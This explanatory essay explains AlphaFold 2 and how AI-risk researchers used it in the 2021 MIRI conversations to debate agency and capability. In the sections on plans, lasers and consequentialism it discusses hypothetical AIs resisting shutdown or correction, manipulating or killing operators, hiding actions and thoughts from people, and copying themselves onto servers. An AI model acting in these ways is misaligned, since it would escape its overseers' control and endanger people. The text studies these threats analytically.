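# How AI risk thinkers read AlphaFold in debates over agency and capability

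## What did AlphaFold do, and what argument did it enter?

AlphaFold is an artificial intelligence system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, built it. In 2020 its second version, AlphaFold 2, came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists use AlphaFold as a tool. People who study the risks of advanced AI took an interest because it solved a fifty-year-old scientific problem without making plans or pursuing aims in the world, and they disagree about what that implies.

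### From sequence to shape

Proteins carry out much of the chemistry of living cells. Some are enzymes, which speed up reactions; others form muscle and horn, or work as hormones and antibodies. Each protein is a string of smaller molecules called amino acids, which generally come in 20 kinds. A string can contain from tens to several thousand amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional structure that gives the protein its function.

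According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024), the American scientist Christian Anfinsen made a protein unfold and found that it folded back into exactly the same shape every time. Anfinsen concluded in 1961 that the amino-acid sequence alone fixes the structure. In principle, then, anyone who knew the sequence could work out the shape. The trouble was the number of candidates. Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a protein of only 100 amino acids could take at least 10^47 shapes, so that a random search for the right one would outlast the age of the universe. A cell needs a few milliseconds. (DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its result, credits Levinthal with a figure of 10^300 for a typical protein. Either number rules out trying every shape.)

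Biologists measured protein structures in the laboratory, mostly by X-ray crystallography, and a single protein could take years. By late 2020, the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of these structures, held about 170,000 of them, while some 180 million protein sequences were known.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes two older approaches to predicting a protein's structure by computer. One simulates the physical forces among the atoms, which is very hard even for proteins of moderate size. The other looks for clues in evolution. Suppose two amino acids sit far apart along the string but touch in the folded protein, one with a positive charge and one with a negative. If a mutation reverses the charge of one, the two no longer attract each other unless the other reverses too. Across many species, therefore, the two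 positions tend to change together, and such a correlation suggests that they touch. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on these evolutionary clues and combines them with some geometry its designers built into the network.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

A user supplies an amino-acid sequence. Standard search programs look for the protein's evolutionary relatives in databases of known sequences, one of which covers more than 2 billion. They line the relatives up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain. If the archive already holds structures of similar proteins, the programs can add a few as templates.

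The network turns this material into two arrays of numbers. One stores features of the aligned sequences. The other has an entry for every pair of residues (the usual word for amino acids once they sit in a chain) and comes to encode how the two lie relative to each other. A stack of 48 processing blocks, the Evoformer, updates both arrays repeatedly. Correlations in the alignment alter the pair entries, and the pair entries in turn affect which parts of the alignment carry most weight. The blocks also work on residues in threes, because all the distances have to fit together in one solid object. If residue A lies within 5 ångströms of B, and B within 5 of C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.)

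Another part of the network, the structure module, produces the coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body with its own position and orientation, and starts with all of them at the same point. Then it moves and turns them in stages. It can break the bonds that hold the chain together, so all parts of the protein can move independently at the same time. The network then takes its own output as a new input and repeats the whole process, which makes the prediction markedly more accurate. The final output is a 3D position for every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus an estimate of how reliable the prediction is for each residue. Jumper and colleagues checked those estimates on 10,795 protein chains newer than anything in the training set and found a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy.

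Jumper and colleagues also examined how a predicted structure develops inside the network. They trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 snapshots of a protein over four passes through the stack. For one protein, LmrP, the final structure appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged pieces of the structure through nearly its full depth before settling. Jumper and colleagues reasonably call this a search, but it is a search over possible shapes of one molecule, and nothing in the design has the network compare how different answers would affect the world.

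No part of AlphaFold's training loss, the quantity that training minimised, depended on what anyone did with a predicted structure afterwards. DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. The main term in the loss was a measure of geometric error called frame-aligned point error. Its calculation superimposes the predicted structure on the true one so that a single residue matches in position and orientation, then measures how far every predicted atom lies from its true place. This is repeated for each residue, and training reduces the resulting distances, with a cap on how much any one can count. Other terms covered distances between residues, hidden entries in the sequence alignment that the network had to fill in, the network's estimates of its own accuracy, side chains and, late in training, implausible chemical bonds.

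Training on measured structures alone gave high accuracy, but DeepMind improved it by also using the network's own predictions. It ran a trained network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of measured structures and these predictions, with the predictions making up three quarters of the examples. The main stages of training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which DeepMind described as relatively modest computing compared with most large models of the time.

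### The CASP14 test

The best-known evidence for AlphaFold 2's accuracy comes from CASP14, the 2020 round of the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction. CASP is a blind test that researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers give entrants only the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined or are still determining. Entrants typically have three weeks to predict the structures. The organisers choose difficult cases, and *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a random recent structure from the archive would on average be easier than most of them.

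CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* gives the exact definition. Each residue has a central carbon atom. Count the percentage of these atoms that fall within 1 Å of their true positions, do the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å, and take the average:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 80% of the atoms within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score 92. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, has said that people in the field informally regard a score of around 90 as competitive with experiment.

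AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category, proteins with no detectable relative among the known structures. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

The margin was large enough to make people suspicious. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts an online meeting in August 2020 at which Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that the group behind the predictions, then anonymous, had either come close to solving the folding problem or cheated. Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, told DeepMind that AlphaFold's models had helped his group solve a structure after close to a decade of failed attempts. This is evidence against cheating, because nobody had that structure to leak. AlphaFold was also accurate outside the competition.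 On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close match in the training set, Jumper and colleagues found a median backbone error of 1.46 Å.

AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment contains fewer than about 30 related sequences, presumably because the evolutionary correlations are then too weak to use. It is also much less accurate on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins in a larger complex.

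### What the system leaves to people

AlphaFold 2 is a narrow system, trained for one kind of task and unable to take up unrelated ones. A person chooses the protein and decides what to do with the predicted coordinates. The system does not pick problems, devise or run experiments, or carry a project forward from one protein to the next. Experimenters had already spent decades measuring the structures it trained on, and the field had reduced a broad scientific question to a task with a fixed input, a fixed output and an agreed score. Inventing a new protein for some purpose is a related but separate problem, and David Baker received the other half of the 2024 Nobel Prize for work on it.

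Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns general agents, which, unlike AlphaFold, can take on many kinds of task and choose their own sequence of actions to complete them. The argument is roughly that hard real-world problems call for plans that still work when circumstances change, and that a system able to find such plans must be good at telling which actions lead to which outcomes. That skill is not tied to any particular goal, so a system that can plan around obstacles to a useful result could also plan around people who want to correct it or switch it off. On this view, developers who make AI capable enough will tend to end up with dangerous planners unless they learn how to avoid it.

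Others expect that AI systems can become more capable without becoming equally agentic, at least at the levels of capability that matter first. They argue that people pursue power partly because they evolved with bodies, in tribes and in danger. Training a system to make predictions or answer questions puts much less pressure on it to develop lasting aims, so it might understand the world better than any person does but have little tendency to act on it.

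Richard Ngo, a researcher on the more hopeful side, used "agency" to mean having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Ngo's example was running a company, which takes memory, motivation and coherence over years. Proving a theorem someone else has stated seems to require much less agency.

In these debates, "consequentialism" means selecting outputs or plans for the outcomes the system predicts they will cause. The term describes a kind of cognition, not the ethical theory of the same name. Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist in the argument, discussed the example of a cat chasing a mouse. Whichever way the mouse runs, the cat's movements tend to end with the mouse being caught, so the cat as a whole behaves like a simple consequentialist. The cat's visual cortex, which only recognises the mouse, is barely consequentialist, if at all.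 By that standard, AlphaFold 2 looks much more like the visual cortex than the whole cat.

A "pivotal act" is an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example was to have an AI build self-replicating nanosystems (designed molecular machines) and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He did not plan on this, but used it to show how much power such an act would need. This is a demanding test for narrow systems, which must be safe and useful and also allow someone to do something decisive with them.

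### The people and the 2021 conversations

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and thinks that making a powerful AI safe is extremely difficult. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, shares much of that outlook and moderated Yudkowsky's exchanges with Ngo. Ngo, who had moved to OpenAI by the time the transcripts came out, expects AI to become very good at understanding the world before it becomes very good at seeking power. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, expects AI to advance gradually as developers scale up existing methods, whereas Yudkowsky expects an abrupt jump. Eric Drexler's *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) models advanced AI as a wide range of services, with agents as one product among them. The report predates AlphaFold 2, so its implications for AlphaFold 2 have to be inferred.

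The other four met in the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of text chats that also included Rohin Shah of DeepMind, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and several others. By MIRI's list, the chats ran from early September to late November 2021. MIRI began publishing the logs that November, and its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final ones. The index page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, calls them informal and largely unedited, and participants try out arguments and withdraw them. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any single remark as the main argument, since what came up depended heavily on what the other person doubted.

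AlphaFold came up in the chats only as an example, and nobody disputed what it had done. Ngo observed that AI already beat people at quite a few tasks without any search general enough to even try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed at once. They disagreed about how far this pattern would continue. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a statement Ngo wrote in late September, starts from the observation that several of AI's "grand challenges" had been solved by systems much less general than people had thought necessary. According to MIRI's summary, Ngo also expected narrow AI to reach superhuman performance in many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky doubted that such research would add up to a pivotal act.

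In order, the main events were these:

- **2018:** DeepMind enters CASP for the first time and wins with the original AlphaFold, still well short of experimental accuracy.
- **January 2019:** The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford publishes Drexler's report, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2, as Drexler later recalled in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*.
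- **November 2020:** The CASP14 results come out. The full paper on AlphaFold 2 follows in July 2021.
- **September 2021 to February 2022:** The MIRI conversations take place and appear online.

There are three main interpretations of AlphaFold 2 in this debate. The first is that it is evidence that AI can become highly capable without becoming a dangerous agent. Soares attributed a similar view to Ngo. The second is that AlphaFold 2 is safe, but systems like it cannot do the tasks that matter most. Yudkowsky made this kind of reply to Ngo when they compared protein folding with designing nanosystems. The third is that AlphaFold 2 provides little evidence about open-ended research, because people had settled the questions, concepts and tests before the network made its first prediction, while researchers doing open-ended work must invent these themselves.

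## Does AlphaFold show that capability can grow without dangerous agency?

AlphaFold 2 is very capable and has no agency in Ngo's sense, so it is a natural example for anyone who thinks AI can become more capable without becoming agentic. In the 2021 conversations, people used it this way only in passing. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the question on 5 and 8 September, Ngo argued mostly from mathematics and from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. Soares was the first to count AlphaFold as evidence for Ngo's side. In notes dated 12 September, he guessed that Ngo would answer Yudkowsky by citing recent progress "from AlphaGo to GPT to AlphaFold" as a sign that people could save the world without the kind of AI Yudkowsky feared, and he invited corrections. (AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.)

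On 25 September Ngo used the example himself. He listed problems that AI had solved without becoming general: chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and DOTA, and "the protein folding problem". He gave AlphaFold half a sentence, and most of his argument does not depend on it.

### Ngo's argument

Ngo's case came out piecemeal over several hours of chat. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Training a system mainly to make predictions about the world does not, by default, give it the mental machinery that people use to pursue goals.
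2. Evolution shaped humans for gaining power and hardly at all for doing science, so the human appetite for power is a poor guide to what a system trained on science would do.
3. GPT-3 can manage a range of reasoning tasks and still has very little agency.
4. There is probably a lot of room between human-level intelligence and the level at which a system's way of solving problems would lead it to try to take over the world.
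5. AI will therefore probably become far better than people at understanding the world, and at work such as research on AI safety, before it becomes far better than people at seeking power.

The claim about prediction rests on the idea that training tends to produce only the traits it rewards. Ngo imagined an AI that had learned to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be very good at finding patterns in the data but forget what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase, though a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little.

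AlphaFold 2 is a very clear example of Ngo's idea. Its training never rewarded it for remembering anything from one protein to the next or for affecting the world, and it does neither. But it also predicts very little about the world. In a later version of the argument, Ngo compared a question-answering AI to a chimpanzee. Chimps have fairly general intelligence, Ngo wrote, but can't easily apply it to science because nothing trained them to, and an AI trained only to answer questions would have similar trouble influencing the world. Beth Barnes, another participant, objected that predicting the world and influencing it plausibly have much more in common than living in a chimp troop and doing science do. This objection is serious for a system that predicts human behaviour, but it hardly applies to AlphaFold 2, whose knowledge of molecular shapes would be little help in influencing anybody.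 For the same reason, AlphaFold 2 is weak evidence about AIs that understand people.

Besides the dangers and the tribal life that shaped human motives, Ngo pointed to what he called the genetic bottleneck. The genome is far too small to hold what an adult knows. In a follow-up chat with the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky estimated that the part of the genome that wires the brain holds about 7.5 megabytes, while the finished brain has some 100 trillion connections. Each child must therefore learn almost everything afresh, and Ngo thought this had made people both better at new tasks and more agentic. Yudkowsky called that "indisputable". AlphaFold 2 had no such bottleneck, since every copy starts out already trained.

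Ngo concluded that building an AI with Einstein's ability at science should be much easier than building one with the same ability at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true "in a certain broad sense", but replied that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how good at science they can make an AI without also making it good at taking over the world. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he worried more about one at Einstein's level.

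GPT-3 mattered to Ngo, who said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had needed to train language models to act in complex environments before getting reasoning out of them. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of memorised "shallow patterns", specific regularities that hold near the training data. He thought it lacked agency because training had not reached "deep problem-solving patterns", methods of reasoning general enough to carry over to unfamiliar domains. For that reason, he also did not expect more of the same to produce a true general intelligence. Ngo saw a continuous range between shallow and deep patterns. He argued that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some from others. He admitted that this position deserved less credit because he had reached it after the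 fact, having been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared.

When Shah summarised the debate in November, Ngo asked him to change the term "narrow AI", because Ngo was defending every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including general ones that only answer questions. He thought catastrophe, if it came, would mostly come from AIs trained with rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments, and much less from AIs that learn to predict text or do bounded tasks. AlphaFold 2, which learned from finished examples and took no actions, is among the safest of the systems he was defending.

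### The theorem prover

Early in the first conversation, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined a system that proves theorems people give it, perhaps trained by having one part set problems and another solve them. He thought it could far surpass humans at mathematics without having any goals about the real world.

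Yudkowsky conceded that a superhuman theorem prover without agency seemed to him much easier to build than most of the alternatives. He imagined aliens promising to rescue humanity in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a well-known statement in number theory. A plausible plan, though not a certain one, would be to build a "shallow mind" that learned a vast stock of proof patterns by playing against itself. Its memory and depth of search might make up for never grasping mathematics as abstractly as people do. The prover would need something to direct its search, because proving a theorem involves pursuing smaller results along the way. A fixed outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, might do that without the system having to reason about itself. Ngo noted that he had meant something stronger, a mind that understands mathematics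 more deeply than any human but perhaps understands nothing else.

Yudkowsky and Ngo largely agreed about mathematics. But Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving theorems, and he objected that science, which was Ngo's real interest, is a different kind of work. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. An AI scientist also has to model the real world in order to form hypotheses about it. Much of science also requires designing experiments, which is already a kind of planning, because it involves searching for setups whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. Ngo replied that these are matters of degree, and that a file of particle collider results is very different from the sights and sounds received through a body one controls. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI that studied only observations it had no part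 in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

AlphaFold 2 belongs in that middle case. Experimenters chose the proteins and measured them, and the network learned from their archived results. Yudkowsky's account therefore covered such a system before anyone in the debate cited AlphaFold 2 as evidence against him. He called such work "a structural step down" from doing science, and added that he couldn't see any pivotal act of that kind either.

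In a comment responding to Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky made another concession, saying he was "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. A general-purpose AI finding a proof of that kind is consistent with what both men allowed, that superhuman mathematics can come before any catastrophe. It does not show what a pure theorem prover would be like, because a general-purpose AI can also do many other kinds of work.

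### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky used a driving analogy to explain why he expected skills to arrive together. A system trained to drive red cars very well could drive blue cars almost as well, because the same patterns apply to both. Developers could train it to refuse blue cars, but they could not expect it to lack the ability just because they had left blue cars out of its training. Driving red cars stands for the useful work people want from AI, and driving blue cars stands for outwitting people and taking over.

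Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly human history. Evolution rewarded chipping flint handaxes and scheming against rivals, and the same brains later turned out to be capable of nuclear physics, which had never helped our ancestors have more children. He had made a related point in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky said that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars. GPT-3 then generalised more widely, with a simpler architecture, than even he had argued for. Ngo thought GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky over Hanson but was also evidence against a tight link between reasoning and pursuing real-world outcomes.

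Yudkowsky argued that ignorance biases people in a predictable direction. Someone who doesn't know what goes into proving a theorem will imagine that it has less in common with manipulating people than it does. Ngo answered that there is an opposite bias, because people tend to lump human abilities together when nobody knows how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any sentient creature must both see and hear.

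Because there is a bias on each side, the car analogy can't settle the dispute by itself. It shows what follows if science and taking over the world are as similar as driving two cars of different colours, but the dispute is about whether they are that similar. For AlphaFold 2, they clearly aren't. It generalised to new proteins, though better to some kinds than others, and nothing suggests that it came close to understanding people.

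Yudkowsky also limited his claim. He said that very little is impossible, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, engineers could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need" to search in a general way, he objected to the wording. He was describing the first such systems that people are likely to stumble on with methods like today's, in the short time he thought they would have. A safe red-car driver would refute this if it turned up by default and could do hard enough work, but not if somebody had designed it with great care.

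Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to saying how hard a task must be to require general intelligence when they returned to the subject after Ngo's write-up. They agreed that gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, can produce some abilities without much general intelligence. Ngo then argued that a village idiot and Einstein have very similar brains, so it would be odd if the research ability of narrow AI reached its limit in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky guessed that the limit was below the village idiot's level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. AlphaFold 2 doesn't settle the disagreement, because it outperforms every human scientist at one task but can't do most of what even a poor scientist does.

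### Plans, lasers and a planner that never acts

Soares suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky were using "consequentialism" in different ways. He read Yudkowsky as saying that consequentialism is a property of the plan, and that the mind that made the plan need not share it. For example, a plan for a Silicon Valley startup that made its founder rich nearly every time anyone followed it would have to cover whatever came up, including how to recognise competitors, find their weak points and put pressure on them. It would have to stay on target when events pushed it off course. Soares thought such a plan was frightening whatever its source, because the ability to stay on target does not determine what the target is.

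He contrasted this with the plan GPT-3 would produce if someone asked it how to save the world. Its steps would ignore circumstances or work against each other. In his example of the second problem, a plan trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which leaves you an orange short. Yudkowsky had compared coherent reasoning to the photons in a laser, all pointing the same way, and Soares extended the comparison in a way Yudkowsky called a good analogy. A laser that has to hit a small, distant target must refocus when it meets fog and redirect itself when it meets mirrors. Soares likened shutting down an AI with a coherent plan to scattering the beam, and changing its aims to putting a mirror in its path. People want the plan to get past every obstacle except those two.

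Soares brought up AlphaFold at this point. He guessed that Ngo found much of the argument plausible but drew the opposite lesson, that people should save the world without lasers and that recent AI showed they might be able to. Soares disagreed. He expected that systems built from shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it, though he admitted that GPT had surprised him.

His list groups together three quite different systems. AlphaGo makes plans on a Go board, and GPT-3 produces text that can include bad plans for anything, but AlphaFold 2 makes no plans. Its output is a set of atomic coordinates, which contains no instructions and overcomes no obstacles, so on Soares's own account nothing in it could be laser-like. AlphaFold 2 shows that people can get great scientific value from an output that isn't a plan. The harder question for Ngo was whether useful plans could also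 be safe.

On 8 September, Ngo had tried to find a way to separate planning ability from agency. He said that the visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing anything, and asked why a planning system couldn't be just as neutral about its plans. Yudkowsky replied that this was asking for "nonwet water", since a plan is a path towards some outcome whatever produces it. Ngo then refined the idea by proposing a system that receives a situation and a goal and returns a plan, but is given only hypothetical situations. He thought such a system would have to reason about consequences but wouldn't be trying to bring anything about. In a later summary, he wrote that a true consequentialist has problem-solving skills and also uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals, while the hypothetical planner has only the skills.

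Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that cares only about hypothetical cases was a coherent thing to build and might be noticeably less dangerous, but he saw several problems. Training on hypothetical cases might not produce such a planner, just as natural selection did not give people an explicit wish to maximise their descendants. A plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in an imagined world might do the same to the real people reading it. Anyone could also describe the real world to the planner and ask for a plan, which would make it as dangerous as the agent Ngo hoped to avoid, without giving it any new drive or desire. Soares pointed out that the planner, unlike an agent, would still only describe plans rather than carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing.

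Ngo next suggested that training might lead a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill the operators is lethal.

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the same question in November, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah thought that having an AI state plans without executing them would raise the level of intelligence at which the problem became fatal, but would not solve it. A deadly plan would have to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out didn't notice where it led. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement. He replied that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands are dangerous, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for that is about as useful as a rock. Shah's point still holds at least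 partly, because there may be valuable plans that people can understand, though neither man had a way to measure how many.

AlphaFold 2 passes the test that Yudkowsky worried the planner might fail. Biologists regularly give it real proteins, and it predicts their shapes just as it does for made-up sequences.

### Does AlphaFold 2 search in the dangerous sense?

Yudkowsky also gave a more abstract description of what he feared, partly because the usual terms had confused people. He spoke of a search for inputs whose results get a high score. In symbols, there is an input x, a function R that works out what x leads to, and a function S that scores the result. The system looks for an x that makes

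S(R(x))

high. For an AI that wants paperclips, x is a course of action, R predicts what the action would cause, and S counts the paperclips. He thought the danger came from the strength of the search, however it worked inside.

AlphaFold 2 does not fit this description when a biologist runs it. The biologist supplies the sequence, so the network has no x to choose. The network does work towards a shape in steps, sometimes rearranging pieces as it goes. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed a similar process in animal vision, where parts of the brain may search for the object that would best explain what the eye receives. Yudkowsky said that if the visual cortex searches at all, it does so locally and has "the epistemic nature rather than the planning nature". The same applies to a network that looks for the shape that best fits a sequence and its evolutionary relatives, because it does not select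 a shape for the effects that shape would have.

The training process fits much better. In training, x is the full set of the network's parameters, R gives the structures the network predicts with them, and S is high when the geometric error is low. Alexander and Yudkowsky came to a similar view of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. Yudkowsky thought GPT-2 was very probably not consequentialist itself, but was part of a larger system that "sort of" was, the training process that made it. The search that produced AlphaFold 2 stopped when DeepMind finished training, and it scored only the network's outputs.

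AlphaFold 2 could also become part of a search. A short program could try thousands of amino-acid sequences, have AlphaFold 2 predict the structure of each, and keep the sequences whose predicted structures are closest to a shape an engineer wants. Now x is the sequence, AlphaFold 2 serves as R, and closeness to the desired shape is S. This fits the description exactly, though nobody has altered the network. As Yudkowsky's remark about the extra line of code suggests, whether a system searches for outcomes can depend on a small program around it. The example also shows the remark's limit, because R here covers only the shapes of proteins, so the search can't take account of a suspicious colleague or an off switch, however long it runs.

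Such a program would resemble AlphaGo, which Yudkowsky regarded as a real consequentialist about a very small world. AlphaGo uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves and favours those that tend to end in a win. He told Alexander that this makes "AlphaWhatever" systems more consequentialist than humans are most of the time. (The label could mislead, since AlphaFold 2 shares the "Alpha" name but doesn't use tree search.) AlphaGo would be frightening if, without being trained to, it lost on purpose to lure people into more games, or copied itself onto badly defended servers to play more.

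His other example was a blender, which can be good at blending apples without having the goal of blending them. He would start to suspect it had that goal if it threw out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, got apples from the fridge, and managed this again in a different kitchen. AlphaFold 2 behaves like the ordinary blender. When it has too few related sequences, it does not look for more or try to get someone to measure the protein.

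Yudkowsky sketched a scale for these differences in comments exchanged with the investor Jaan Tallinn. They placed systems that merely repeat behaviour that worked before at the bottom. Next come "imaginative" consequentialists, which use a model of the world to find new routes to an outcome. Above those are systems that plan over long periods, then systems that hide their actions from people, and finally systems that hide their thoughts as well. Yudkowsky put MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns the rules of a game and plans with them, on the second level, though he thought it didn't generalise much. AlphaFold 2 barely fits the lowest level, because it only answers each question it is given and has no behaviour to repeat.

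He also expected the AI that kills people to be something that "can get more dangerous when you turn up a dial on it", as MuZero can search deeper with more computing power. AlphaFold 2 has a dial of sorts, the number of times it feeds its output back in, but turning it up gives the network further attempts at the same molecule.

### How much should AlphaFold change anyone's mind?

AlphaFold 2 is a real case of high capability without dangerous agency. Its strength as evidence depends on how much it would have surprised someone who doubted that capability can grow without such agency. Yudkowsky had readily agreed that AI could beat people at some tasks without general search, so one more such task need not have surprised him much.

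Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let N be the view that capability without agency extends well into science and engineering, and Y the view that it stops far short of the tasks that would change the world. When someone observes E, the odds change like this:

new odds of N to Y = old odds × P(E if N) / P(E if Y)

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody in the debate proposed them, and each row starts from even odds.

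| Observation | Chance if N | Chance if Y | Ratio | New probability of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow system without agency predicts protein structures | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 55% |
| A narrow system without agency designs a working nanosystem within some fixed period | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 97% |
| No such system does so in that period | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 41% |

AlphaFold moves the probability from 50% to 55%. A narrow designer of nanosystems would nearly settle the question, even though its probability under N is only 0.30, because it would be so unlikely on the other view. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility, calling a nanoengineer that never learned enough to see "the big picture containing humans" one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance. The last row shows a drawback of using such a system as the test, since the evidence slowly shifts towards Yudkowsky's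 view as long as none appears.

Someone could reasonably choose different numbers for AlphaFold. Yudkowsky said that in 2008 he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2 would become possible in 2021 at a "prehuman level of general intelligence". Failing to foresee this is different from expecting it not to happen, and Ngo had not foreseen it either. But a reader who takes Yudkowsky's remark to mean that his view made AlphaFold unlikely might lower the 0.75 to 0.30, which would raise the ratio to 3 and the probability of N to 75%.

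Ngo's better argument rests on a series of cases, of which AlphaFold is the latest. If chess, Go, StarCraft, DOTA and protein folding each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would multiply the odds by about 2.5 and raise the probability of N to 71%. But that calculation wrongly treats the cases as independent. All five had a clear measure of success and plenty of data or practice games, so anyone who had already concluded that AI can master such problems without becoming general would have learned little from AlphaFold. Cases without those advantages would strengthen the argument most.

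The numbers for Y are the weakest in the table because Yudkowsky's theory did not include any. In their next conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what his account of goal-directed minds had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky offered everyday predictions, such as that someone who wants money and runs into a regulation will look for a way round it. Ngo replied that these were so familiar that they did little to show whether Yudkowsky was applying the theory correctly to future AI. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human beings are the only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from, and that he had to reason from those as best he could.

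Soares then tried to say what Yudkowsky's view did rule out. He thought Yudkowsky seemed fairly confident that there would be no long "half-capable" period between systems made of shallow patterns and frightening, laser-like planners. Much of Ngo's hope, Soares thought, lay in that period. Yudkowsky seemed reluctant to be held even to this, writing, "I don't get to yell at reality if that happens?"

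## Is predicting protein structures close to the tasks that would change the world?

Towards the end of the conversation on 8 September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how solving protein folding differs from designing nanotechnology that, say, assembles itself into a computer. A few minutes later, Yudkowsky said the question seemed "potentially cruxy" to him, meaning that his wider view might depend on the answer. He said that if building protein factories that build nanofactories that build useful nanomachines needed no kind of thinking that protein folding doesn't, people could perhaps do it safely with "AlphaFold 3, which would be just as safe as AlphaFold 2". AlphaFold 3 did not exist at the time. He meant a stronger narrow system of the same sort, and he did not think it would be enough for the job.

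He thought that anyone with a specific explanation of why nobody has yet built a machine that designs nanosystems would see that this takes different kinds of thinking from predicting protein structures. In his view, people with no detailed picture of either task assume that a program that does one could do the other, because both sound like "thinky things".

Proteins matter here because cells already contain working molecular machines. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several examples. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. A protein called kinesin carries cargo through nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second. Ribosomes, the cell's assembly machines, build whatever protein their RNA instructions specify.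 But protein is a weak material, because the forces that hold a folded chain in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. A designer would therefore start with proteins, which laboratories can already make, and use them to build something stronger, much as the body uses proteins to lay down bone. AlphaFold 2 helps with the first stage by predicting what shape a protein will take.

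### Why a safe system might not count

Yudkowsky's interest in nanotechnology came from his view of how AI could destroy the world. He expected that once dangerously powerful general AI was possible, only a few groups would have it for between three months and two years. After that, too many people would have it, and one of them would scale it up enough to destroy the world. He thought somebody had to carry out a "pivotal act" in the interval to prevent this. He said that if people could do that without a superhuman AI, they could do it now, and he knew of no act that would work.

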